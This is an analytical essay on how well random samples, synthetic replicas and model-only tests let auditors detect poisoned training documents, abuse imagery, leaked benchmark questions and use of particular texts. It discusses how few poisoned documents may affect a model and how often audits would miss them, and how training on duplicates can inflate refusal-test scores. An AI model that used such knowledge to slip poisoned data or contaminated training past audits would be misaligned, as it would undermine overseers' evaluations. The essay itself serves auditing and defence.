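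Poisoned data may still be harmful when it makes up a small share of a large corpus. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect. Its experiments include mixtures of 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones. Sampling would work well against that particular mixture, since a 1 per cent sample would have a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one poisoned example.

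### Drawing a document is not the same as recognising it

The formula assumes that the auditor will recognise a poisoned document on sight. If a reviewer recognises each one with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one falls to

P = 1 − (1 − f·r)ᵏ

A reviewer who recognises one poisoned document in ten has a 22 per cent chance of success with a 1 per cent sample, the same as a perfect reviewer with a 0.1 per cent sample.

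Experts can vary widely in how well they do such tasks. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers read medical cases and judged whether the treatment had harmed the patient. The best reviewer caught an estimated 93 per cent of the harmful cases and the worst caught 6 per cent, with an average of 65 per cent. At that average rate, an auditor who read a 1 per cent sample of a corpus containing 250 poisoned documents would have an 80 per cent chance of catching at least one.

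Even that figure is probably too high, because documents from one attacker are likely to resemble each other, so a reviewer who misses one may miss them all. In the extreme case, the reviewer recognises either all of the poisoned documents or none, and the chance of success is r multiplied by the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. That is 0.65 × 0.92, or 60 per cent, and a larger sample could not raise it above 65 per cent.

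False alarms are another difficulty. A one per cent sample of ten billion documents contains 100 million, so software would have to screen most of them. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, the auditor would have to check about 100,000 false alarms to find, on average, 2.5 poisoned documents.

Finding no dangerous documents in a sample is also weaker evidence of their absence if reviewers miss some of them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for drug trials that find no side effects, but first tells readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If a reviewer catches 65 per cent of dangerous documents and finds none in a sample of a million, a corpus of one billion could still contain up to about 4,600, compared with 3,000 if the reviewer caught them all.

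### Searching the whole dataset

Auditors who know exactly what they are looking for can get much better results by searching the whole corpus than by sampling it. The clearest examples are searches for images of child sexual abuse. Child protection groups keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from known images. A computer can compare these with the hashes of every image in a dataset, so nobody has to look at the images.

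In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) used this and other methods to find many hundreds of known abuse images through LAION-5B, a public set of links to 5.8 billion images. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and ran its own search with 16.2 million hashes from child protection groups. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matching links, or 0.000038 per cent of the dataset.

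A random sample of one million entries would have had a 32 per cent chance of containing at least one of those links. A sample of 5.8 million would have had an 89 per cent chance, and would have contained about two on average. Finding one or two might have been enough to prompt an investigation, but LAION wanted to remove all of the links, and a sample would have missed nearly all of them.

Some rare material is common enough to appear in a modest random sample. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a search of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images used to train nudity detectors. The search found nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to show child abuse, or that were otherwise harmful images of minors. A random sample of 10,000 images would have contained about ten of them.

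Large developers, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, already scan their training data for child sexual abuse images, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon's scans led to hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025, but the company had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches and acknowledged that a high percentage were false positives. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, adds that for months the public thought the 380,000 reports from the first half of the year were about AI-generated images, when they were hash matches from training data.

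Sampling could have made those counts more informative. Suppose a body legally authorised to view the material had checked a random 400 of the 380,000 matches and confirmed 100 of them. It could then have estimated that about 95,000 of the matches were real, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 79,000 to 111,000.

A search of the whole dataset still finds only what the searchers can describe. LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper limit because many were probably dead, but it is a limit only on material already on the lists. Thiel's search also found new candidates, which outside experts then verified. LAION's search would also have missed altered copies, because it compared exact hashes, which change if someone resizes an image.

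Auditors have no comparable list for most of the text that worries them, such as poisoned documents or exercises that reward cheating. By reading randomly chosen records, they can notice a problem that nobody thought to search for, if it is common enough to appear in the sample. They can then search the whole corpus for it.

### Clusters and duplicates

The standard error formula assumes that the auditor draws each document separately. It may be easier for a developer to hand over whole files or websites, but pages from the same site tend to be alike, so each extra page adds less information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

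design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of documents from each cluster, such as a website, and ρ measures how alike those documents are, from 0 (no more alike than any other documents) to 1 (identical). Suppose an auditor receives 100 pages from each of 100 websites, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 20.8, so the 10,000 pages are only about as informative as 480 pages drawn independently.

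Rare items can be hard to find when they are clustered and the developer samples whole websites. If all 250 poisoned documents are on one website and the developer draws 1 per cent of websites, the chance of including that site is 1 per cent. Drawing 1 per cent of individual documents instead gives a 92 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document, because it doesn't matter which website they are on.

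Sometimes the auditor needs complete groups of related records. A random 1 per cent of chatbot conversations would seldom include two from the same user, so it could not show how one user's conversations changed over time. The developer could instead draw a random 1 per cent of users and provide all of their conversations.

A random sample can also hide duplicates. A 1 per cent sample has a 1 in 100 chance of including any given document, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both copies of a duplicated page. A corpus in which every page appeared twice would look almost free of duplicates in such a sample. Repetition affects what a model learns, so an auditor who wants to measure it should ask the developer to count the copies in the full corpus and attach that number to each sampled record, along with how many times the model was trained on it.

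Duplicates also make it harder to extrapolate from a sample. In the CommonPool audit, 20 of the 168 résumés appeared more than once across image-hosting sites. The estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 is for images, so the number of people is probably smaller. Hong and colleagues warn that duplicates in a small subset may not represent the full dataset.

### Stratified and targeted samples

A uniform sample will contain hardly any preference comparisons if the corpus has only one million of them among ten billion documents. In a stratified sample, the developer divides the corpus into parts, or strata, and draws a chosen number of records from each. If the developer drew 100,000 records, all from the preference data, the sample would include 10 per cent of the comparisons. If 50 of the comparisons were corrupt, the stratified sample would include at least one of them with probability 99.5 per cent,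 compared with 0.05 per cent for a uniform sample of the same size.

Sampling the later stages of training more heavily is probably the most useful change an auditor could ask for, because those stages use so little data and can affect behaviour so much. The developer has to do little more than label each record with its stage of training. But the change helps only if the problem is in the part of the corpus the auditor chose to sample heavily.

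To describe the whole corpus from a stratified sample, the auditor must weight each stratum by its true size. Kreutzer and colleagues drew the same number of lines from small and large languages, then averaged the results in two ways. In CCAligned, 29 per cent of sentences were correct in the average language. Weighting the languages by size raised the figure to 54 per cent, which estimates the share of correct sentences across all the sampled languages together. Neither figure describes the full dataset, because the researchers chose languages that were small or that volunteers could read.

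Targeted sampling can find more harmful records by drawing more heavily from those that look suspicious. LAION's classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. Most of the matches with known abuse images scored above 0.95, while only about 3 per cent of the dataset, or 176 million entries, scored above 0.45. If nearly all the matches were in that 3 per cent, a random sample of 5.8 million entries from it would have contained about 74 matches, compared with two in a uniform sample of the same size.

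Some of that concentration may come from how the matches were found. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Thiel had checked links that the classifier flagged as unsafe, so those matches could hardly have had low scores. An auditor should therefore also draw some records from the part of the corpus that looks safe.

Suppose the developer samples 10 per cent of the flagged documents and 0.1 per cent of the rest, and the auditor finds 40 dangerous documents in the first sample and two in the second. Each dangerous document represents ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second, so the estimated total is 400 plus 2,000, or 2,400. Most of the dangerous documents would then be ones the classifier had not flagged. The estimate is very rough, because finding two is compatible with anything from about 240 to 7,200 dangerous documents in the second group, but an auditor who looked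 only at flagged documents would have estimated a total of 400.

Auditors can also use each discovery to search for similar material. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that Thiel's team found 27 matches with known abuse images in one segment of LAION's data, then searched for the images most similar to each, which produced 2,773 candidates. This is an efficient way to find more of the same material, but it gives little information about how common the material is, because the candidates' probabilities of selection are unknown.

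### Why a replica cannot do the same for rare items

All of these calculations depend on the sample's records being real and each having had a known chance of selection. If a sample contains a poisoned document, the corpus does too. If the sample contains none, the auditor can calculate how many it could plausibly have missed.

Unlike a random sample, a synthetic replica includes a rare document with a probability the auditor doesn't know. If the replica contains none, the auditor therefore can't use any version of the rule of three to put an upper limit on how common such documents are in the corpus. A replica of ten billion documents would be as large as the corpus but could still omit all 250 poisoned documents, because generators favour what many documents share.

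Rare items in a synthetic replica are hard to interpret. When Kapar and colleagues repeated a heart attack study on synthetic data, one small group of patients typically more than doubled in size. A random sample could have missed some of those patients, but all the patients in it would have come from the original data.

Differential privacy makes the problem worse by design. With δ set to zero, adding a record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε. A result that is impossible without the record stays impossible with it, because e^ε times zero is zero. The same argument works for 250 records, removed one at a time. Anything that appears in a replica made with this guarantee could therefore have appeared even if the corpus contained no poison, so the auditor would need real records to find out whether the corpus was poisoned.

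## Can partial data show that test questions leaked into training?

A random sample of a corpus can prove that some of a benchmark's questions leaked into training, and it can support an estimate of how many copies the corpus contains. It can't show that a benchmark is clean, and it usually understates how many different questions leaked. A synthetic replica is poor evidence either way, because it tends to lose real copies and can contain test questions that were never in the corpus. Auditors can also look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour, but current methods for doing this often give wrong results.

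### Why leaked questions matter for safety

Developers use benchmark scores when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says these scores inform decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

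Leaked questions can skew results in either direction, depending on the test. A model trained on questions from a test of hacking skill may look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If the leaked questions come from a refusal test, the model may look safer than it is.

The best-documented leak involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing tasks from open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 prompted three other models over 15 turns per task to try to make them recite it. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the task text. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

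*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much such leaks inflate scores. When contaminated tasks were excluded, the scores of the ten leading entries fell by up to 11.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9 per cent on a harder benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the fall was over 20 per cent for tasks that take one to four hours but under 10 per cent for shorter ones. The models might have solved some of the excluded tasks without the leaks, so these figures may overstate the inflation. If the pattern is right, contamination distorts scores most on difficult tasks, which are the ones that show whether a model has gained a new ability.

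### Matching words and matching meaning

Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes one version, in which software splits each benchmark item into its question, its answer and any accompanying passage, and indexes every run of eight tokens. The software looks for the same runs in each training document, extends any match token by token, and scores the document by how much of the item appears in it. The developers removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher.

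This method misses paraphrased or translated test questions. It can also raise false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reading test built from Wikipedia passages, where a match may show only that the model was trained on Wikipedia.

To find reworded questions, an auditor can compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

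cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. Two texts on the same topic can score highly without posing the same problem, so a judge model then checks the closest pairs for duplicates. This method misses duplicates that the embedding model ranks too low to reach the judge, and any that the judge misclassifies.

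Embedding a whole corpus takes a lot of compute. *IronLLM* (2026) used word matching on the model's pretraining text and embedding search only on its fine-tuning data.

### A search of Olmo 3's training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the training data that the Allen Institute for AI published for its Olmo 3 models. The search covered a random 1 per cent of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning examples, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning prompts used in later stages. Embedding this text, about 260 gigabytes, took two days on eight high-end AI chips.

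The search was for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose or solve the same problem as a test question in different words. One test question was to write a Python function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and the search found a short function in another programming language that does this. Another was to write a function that sorts a dictionary by its values, and the search found code with the same instruction in Chinese.

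The researchers compared every test question with every text in the five datasets they searched. For two coding benchmarks, they took up to 100 matches per question from each dataset, either the closest matches or a random selection from the closest 0.1 per cent. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge each pair and Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs that Flash flagged.

The results differed greatly between benchmarks:

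- MBPP consists of simple Python exercises. Every problem had at least one semantic duplicate.
- CodeForces consists of problems from programming contests. At least one duplicate turned up for 75.9 per cent of them.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles in which the solver works out, say, who lives in which house. At least 49.5 per cent of the test set appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. (The Olmo team has since fixed this.)
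- MuSR includes long murder mysteries. The researchers found no duplicates of these.

They also ran standard filters on the confirmed pairs from the two coding benchmarks. The best single filter, a 50-character text match that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3 per cent of the MBPP pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9 and 0.6 per cent. The Olmo team had already filtered the corpus, so the most obvious duplicates may have been removed before the search began, and the filters might do better on an unfiltered corpus.

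Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. In 63 per cent of the CodeForces pairs they classified, and 43 per cent of the MBPP pairs, the two items were different problems that the same algorithm solves. For example, one MBPP question asks for the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its match asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A critic could fairly call this studying rather than leakage, since recognising where a standard method applies is part of what a programming test should measure.

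### The judge's errors

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. It recognised at least 96 per cent of the pairs that stated the same task. When the test question was a special case of the training item, it missed 30.4 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 per cent of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds, since the judge missed real duplicates and was never given the more distant matches. But false positives inflate the figures, especially when a single match is enough to count a problem as contaminated. With 100 matches from each of five datasets, the judge would check 500 pairs per problem. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, a problem with no duplicates would have about 25 false matches. The second judge should have removed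 many of these, but even a combined false positive rate of one in 1,000 would give about 234 false pairs across the 468 CodeForces problems, compared with 1,150 confirmed pairs in total.

About 90 per cent of MBPP problems had a duplicate as their single closest match, which is far too many for false positives to explain. For CodeForces, the figure was only 28 per cent, rising to 76 per cent as the judge checked more pairs. The true share for CodeForces could be higher or lower than 76 per cent.

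### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or synthetic semantic duplicates of one half, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves. To see whether any improvement carried over, they also tested it on control benchmarks in related areas: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

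The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For MuSR, the semantic duplicates are rewritten stories with the same underlying logic. For ZebraLogic they are paraphrased puzzles, and for MBPP they are reworded tasks with new Python solutions.

| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies: half used in training | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
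| Exact copies: held-out half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates: half used in training | 85.8 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| Semantic duplicates: held-out half | 86.2 | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| Control benchmark before fine-tuning | 28.3 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| Control benchmark after semantic duplicates | 29.3 | 49.3 | 67.0 |

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised MuSR scores about as much as fine-tuning on exact copies, and the gain was just as large on mysteries the model had not trained on. Fine-tuning on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark's questions, including new ones, but not at related tasks.

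The evidence for the second half of that claim is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24 per cent, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge asks science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best match because it also asks for short Python functions, and the score on it rose by 12 points. Some of the gain on MuSR may also come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, because worked answers from a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, produced smaller gains.

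The researchers then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. For MBPP, about 40 per cent of the matches in the closest 0.1 per cent were duplicates, which implies that roughly 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate any given problem. To apply this rate to MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out mysteries, and 13 to 17 points higher on the mysteries whose duplicates they had seen, than the same models did after training on clean data.

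This level of contamination may be realistic for elementary Python exercises, but Olmo 3's real post-training data contained no MuSR duplicates. Olmo 3 showed no gain on held-out mysteries after five passes, and part of its gap with the clean model after ten passes arose because the clean model's score fell.

None of these benchmarks measures safety, but if refusal tests behave like MuSR, keeping half of a test's questions secret would not protect it. Training on duplicates of the public half would also raise the score on the secret half, and the model might still comply with dangerous requests that look different from those in the test.

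### What a 1 per cent sample would have found

The researchers found the ZebraLogic copies by searching all of the data. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles, so 49.5 per cent is 495. If each of those appeared once among the 169,000 reinforcement learning prompts, a random 1 per cent sample of the prompts would have contained about five copies on average, with a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one.

The sample would almost certainly have exposed the leak, but it would have contained only five of the 495 leaked puzzles. Scaling up from those five gives an estimate of 500 leaked copies, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 160 to 1,170. The auditor would also want to know how many different puzzles those copies cover, which this estimate doesn't show. If each of the 495 puzzles had appeared ten times in the training data, the sample would have held about 50 copies of 47 different puzzles, still under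 5 per cent of the test set.

Repeats within the sample help indicate how many different puzzles leaked. If the leak consisted of five puzzles with 99 copies each, a sample would also contain about five hits, but the chance that five hits were all different puzzles would be less than 4 per cent. An auditor who found five different puzzles could therefore be fairly confident that many more had leaked.

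A sample can thus show that a benchmark leaked, and it can be used to estimate the number of copies or the rate of duplicates, such as the 4 in 10,000 for MBPP. But it gives only a lower bound on the share of questions that leaked. The CodeForces figure is also a lower bound, if we ignore the judge's false positives, because the unsearched 99 per cent of the pretraining data may contain duplicates of the remaining problems.

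Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing like MuSR in their 1 per cent sample of the pretraining data. By the rule of three, the full data could still contain up to about 300 copies, enough to cover all 250 mysteries. That limit assumes the copies are in separate documents. If somebody had posted the whole benchmark as one file, a 1 per cent sample of documents would have missed it 99 times out of 100.

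Contaminated documents can be very rare. *FLUX* (2026) used word matching to search 62 million documents for nine benchmarks and found 243 contaminated documents. A random 1 per cent sample would have had a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But 117 of the 243 contained questions from MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, while two other benchmarks appeared in only one document each. The sample would have had only a 1 per cent chance of finding the leak for each of those two benchmarks.

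### Why a replica fails in both directions

A synthetic replica of the same reinforcement learning data would probably not contain the exact copies. The 495 puzzles make up about 0.3 per cent of the prompts, which may be enough for a generator to learn that the data includes logic puzzles. It would then produce new puzzles, and a word-matching search for ZebraLogic questions would find nothing.

A replica can also make a clean corpus look contaminated. A generator that writes thousands of Python exercises is likely to include one on the volume of a sphere, and a judge would count it as a duplicate of the MBPP question whether or not the corpus contained one. Even an exact match could come from the generator's earlier training on public data, since models such as GPT-5.2 can reproduce details of SWE-bench Verified.

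Synthetic text can be almost indistinguishable from the original data without revealing whether any particular test question was in that data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested how easily a classifier could tell real text from a generator's imitation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored between 0.79 and 0.90 when the generator had learned from 2,000 documents, and between 0.51 and 0.57 when the generator had learned from nearly the whole dataset.

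### Tests that need only the model

An auditor without any training data can try to detect contamination by testing the model itself. OpenAI's method of prompting models to recite a benchmark gives convincing evidence when it succeeds, but it can miss models that learned from the questions without memorising their wording.

Oren and colleagues use the order of the questions instead. Most public benchmarks come as a file in a fixed order, and if that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for it. The auditor calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its original order, then does the same for many shuffled versions:

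p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the original) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the original order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, p is 0.01, meaning a clean model would produce a result this extreme only 1 per cent of the time. A more sensitive version divides the file into sections, compares the original order of each section with the average of its shuffles, and combines the results.

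To test the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each. They detected all seven sets inserted ten or more times and none of the three inserted once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

The ordering test is one of the few with a known false positive rate. But it works only if the auditor has the model's probabilities and the model was trained on the questions word for word and in their original order. The test would probably have missed the ZebraLogic leak, because the puzzles were separate training prompts, and it cannot detect paraphrases.

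The false positive guarantee also fails if the file's original order was not arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspected this of at least 14 of MMLU's 57 test files. They found little evidence of contamination in five public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), however, reports using the test with multilingual benchmarks on several models of about 7 billion parameters and finding contamination in all but one. That contamination may have been real, or some of the files may have had a meaningful order.

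Newer tests drop the need for a fixed order. They build on membership inference, which means testing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Zarzecki and colleagues evaluated three of them:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the model's behaviour on the benchmark with its behaviour on similar questions that it has definitely not seen. It worked well when the two sets were closely matched. Otherwise it could mistake a difference in style or difficulty for training, and it wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on parts of two benchmarks.
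- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces the unseen questions with synthetic ones. It was right in 12 of 32 cases when the generator had only 2,000 documents to learn from, and in 23 of 32 when it had nearly the full dataset. Most benchmarks are too small to train a good generator.
- CoDeC shows the model an example from the benchmark and checks whether this makes it less confident about another question, which can be a sign of memorisation. It gave similar scores to the training and test portions of the same dataset, so it could not tell which one the model had seen.

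Across 25 models, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60 per cent. The largest model had 27 billion parameters. The researchers mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, methods based on word probabilities become less reliable when the training data contains reworded versions of the test questions.

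A negative result may also mean that the test had little chance of finding anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of questions that an auditor needs for an 80 per cent chance of detection, with a 5 per cent false positive rate:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α · e))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model saw in training, and e measures how differently the model behaves on questions it has seen. To calculate e, the gap between the average scores for seen and unseen questions is divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. If e is 0.5, the auditor needs about 100 questions when half the benchmark leaked, 2,500 when a tenth leaked, and 250,000 when 1 per cent leaked. These figures are rough because the formula proved inaccurate in experiments where it gave a small number of questions. But MuSR has only 250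 murder mysteries and ZebraLogic 1,000 puzzles, so on either benchmark a test of this strength would usually miss a leak of a few per cent.

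## Can partial data show whether a particular text was used in training?

A random sample can prove that a developer trained on a particular text, but only if the text happens to be in the sample. A synthetic replica with strong privacy protection is designed to hide whether any particular text was used. Auditors can also test the model using membership inference, which rarely works for a single text but can work for a collection if the auditor has suitable texts to compare it with. Synthetic data can sometimes provide these comparison texts.

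### Looking for a text in a sample

Suppose a writer wants to know whether a developer trained a model on one of their short stories, and an auditor has a random 1 per cent sample of the corpus. Finding the story in the sample would show that the developer used it. But if the corpus contains one copy, the sample will omit it 99 times out of 100, so not finding it is almost no evidence that the developer didn't use it. An auditor who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the developer had used the story should lower that only to 49.7 per cent.

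A sample is more informative about a large collection than about a single text. If the corpus contained all 1,000 articles from a local newspaper, a 1 per cent sample would include about ten of them, and the chance of including none would be about 1 in 23,000. An auditor who found none could safely conclude that the developer had not used the whole archive. The developer could still have used 100 of the articles, since the sample would have a 37 per cent chance of missing them all.

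### How differential privacy limits detection

Suppose the auditor has a private replica instead, and some rule for deciding from it whether the developer used the story. Let S be the set of replicas for which the rule gives the answer "yes", D the corpus with the story, and D′ the same corpus without it. The rule's true positive rate is the chance of a "yes" when the story was in the corpus, or Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. Its false positive rate is the chance of a "yes" when it was not, or Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so it directly limits the gap between these rates:

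true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

With an epsilon of 1, a negligible delta and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the auditor can detect at most 2.7 per cent of the texts the developer used. Random guessing would detect 1 per cent. The limit applies to every detection rule, including one that involves training a new model on the replica, and a larger replica does not raise it.

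The limit is looser for a group of texts. As with several documents by one person, epsilon is multiplied by the number of texts, and delta also grows. Epsilon is multiplied because removing each text can change the probability by another factor of e^ε. With an epsilon of 1 and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the auditor could detect at most 7.4 per cent of pairs, 20 per cent of groups of three and 55 per cent of groups of four. For groups of five the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it no longer sets a limit.

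The guarantee does not rule out detecting five texts, though an auditor may not be able to do so in practice. If the developer counts everything by one author as a single record, the limit for that author's whole output stays at 2.7 per cent. With an epsilon of 10, the formula sets no useful limit even for one text.

### When a replica leaks

Many replicas have no privacy guarantee, or have one with an epsilon so large that the guarantee hardly limits what can leak. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test how much a synthetic dataset leaks in practice. The data holder flips a coin for each real record, makes the replica from the records that come up heads, and keeps the rest as a control group. Software then lists rare details, such as phone numbers that appear in only one person's record, and counts how many from each group turn up in the replica.

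The generator never received the control group, so a match with that group is a "phantom" disclosure, which may be a coincidence or a detail the underlying model learned from other data. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small language model on half of a finance dataset that contained many invented personal details. The synthetic records reproduced 763 details that were unique to one real record, 492 from the training half and 271 from the control group. If phantoms were equally common in both halves, about 221 of the 492 training matches were real leaks. An auditor who took every match as proof that the generator had used the record would have been wrong about the 271 control matches, more than a third of the total.

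When the researchers used private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 10, matches fell to 26, with 15 from the training half and 11 from the control group. This split is consistent with chance, so the replica was safer than its weak formal guarantee required, at least against this test.

Asking a model to rewrite each record was much less safe, even with instructions not to copy sentences or personal details. In the Postings dataset, 116 of the 121 matching details came from the training half. With two equal halves, a differentially private process should on average take at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of its matches from the training half, which is 73 per cent for an epsilon of 1. After allowing for chance, Amin and colleagues put the share in Postings at 84 per cent or more, which rules out an epsilon below about 1.6.

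They also compared texts by meaning. Among the most distinctive readers' comments from the *New York Times*, a comment that the model had rewritten was closer to the synthetic data than a control comment 93 per cent of the time. An auditor with that synthetic data could often tell whether a distinctive comment was in the original data. But synthetic data that lets an auditor do this reliably doesn't protect the original records, so a careful developer would not release it.

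The coin-flip test requires the real records, so usually only the developer can run it. Passing it is also weak evidence of safety, because the test can find only the kinds of leak its software is built to detect.

### Testing the model instead

A model can retain traces of a text even if the auditor has none of the corpus. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found such traces in classifiers trained through commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's. With a language model, the auditor usually starts from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

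loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Training on a text tends to lower its loss. But a standard legal notice will have a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it, and an unusual poem may still have a high loss after training. The auditor therefore also calculates the loss under a reference model, which should be as similar as possible to the developer's model but trained without the text. Suppose the story has a loss of 2.80 under the developer's model and 2.86 under the reference model, a difference of 0.06.

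The auditor then sets a threshold by calculating the same difference for, say, 1,000 texts that they know neither model was trained on. If ten of these have a difference above 0.05, a threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive rate of 1 per cent on those texts, and the story counts as detected.

Simpler tests don't use a reference model. Some use only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and others divide the loss by the text's size after ordinary compression. These tests need much less compute, but they mostly measure how predictable a text is.

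### How well the tests work on language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to measure how well one of the strongest known tests could perform. For each test, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web text, to see how models behaved when trained with and without each text.

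When the researchers trained the models in a typical way, with one pass through the data, the test ranked a text from the training data above one that was not in it between 55 and 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently flagged for one model, 713 had been in its training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Repetition made detection easier. For another model, the share of correct rankings rose from 62 to 74 per cent when the researchers trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

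Tests that don't use trained reference models do worse. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took models partway through training and compared texts already used in their training with texts scheduled for later. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two sets did not differ in any other systematic way. None of the six tests was significantly better than guessing on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

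The most informative experiment so far is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using the same 50 billion tokens in the same order except for some inserted documents. They matched candidate documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The institute's own model served as a nearly perfect reference, which a real auditor would not have.

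The researchers focused on 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and the model had not seen either document before. In 85 per cent of these pairs, the inserted document's score rose more than its partner's. But the effect varied so much between documents that few stood out. The table shows how many inserted documents the test detected at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The adjusted scores allow for the amount of random noise in each document's score.

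| Threshold | Plain score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all kinds of text | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| A separate one for each kind of text | 16.5% | 31.4% |

The lowest figure is not much higher than the 2.7 per cent that a private replica with an epsilon of 1 could allow. Tests without a reference model detected at most 1.6 per cent. With plain scores and separate thresholds, the test detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5 per cent of full scientific papers.

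As in a search for poisoned documents, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If only 0.2 per cent of the documents an auditor checks were in the training data, and the test detects 3.8 per cent of those, more than 99 in 100 flagged documents will be ones the developer never used.

Repetition made papers easier to detect here too. The test detected 6 per cent of papers that appeared once, 14 per cent of those that appeared twice, 41 per cent of those that appeared four times and 79 per cent of those that appeared eight times. The later figures are rough because they come from only about 100 pairs each. After the institute's full recipe, which included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

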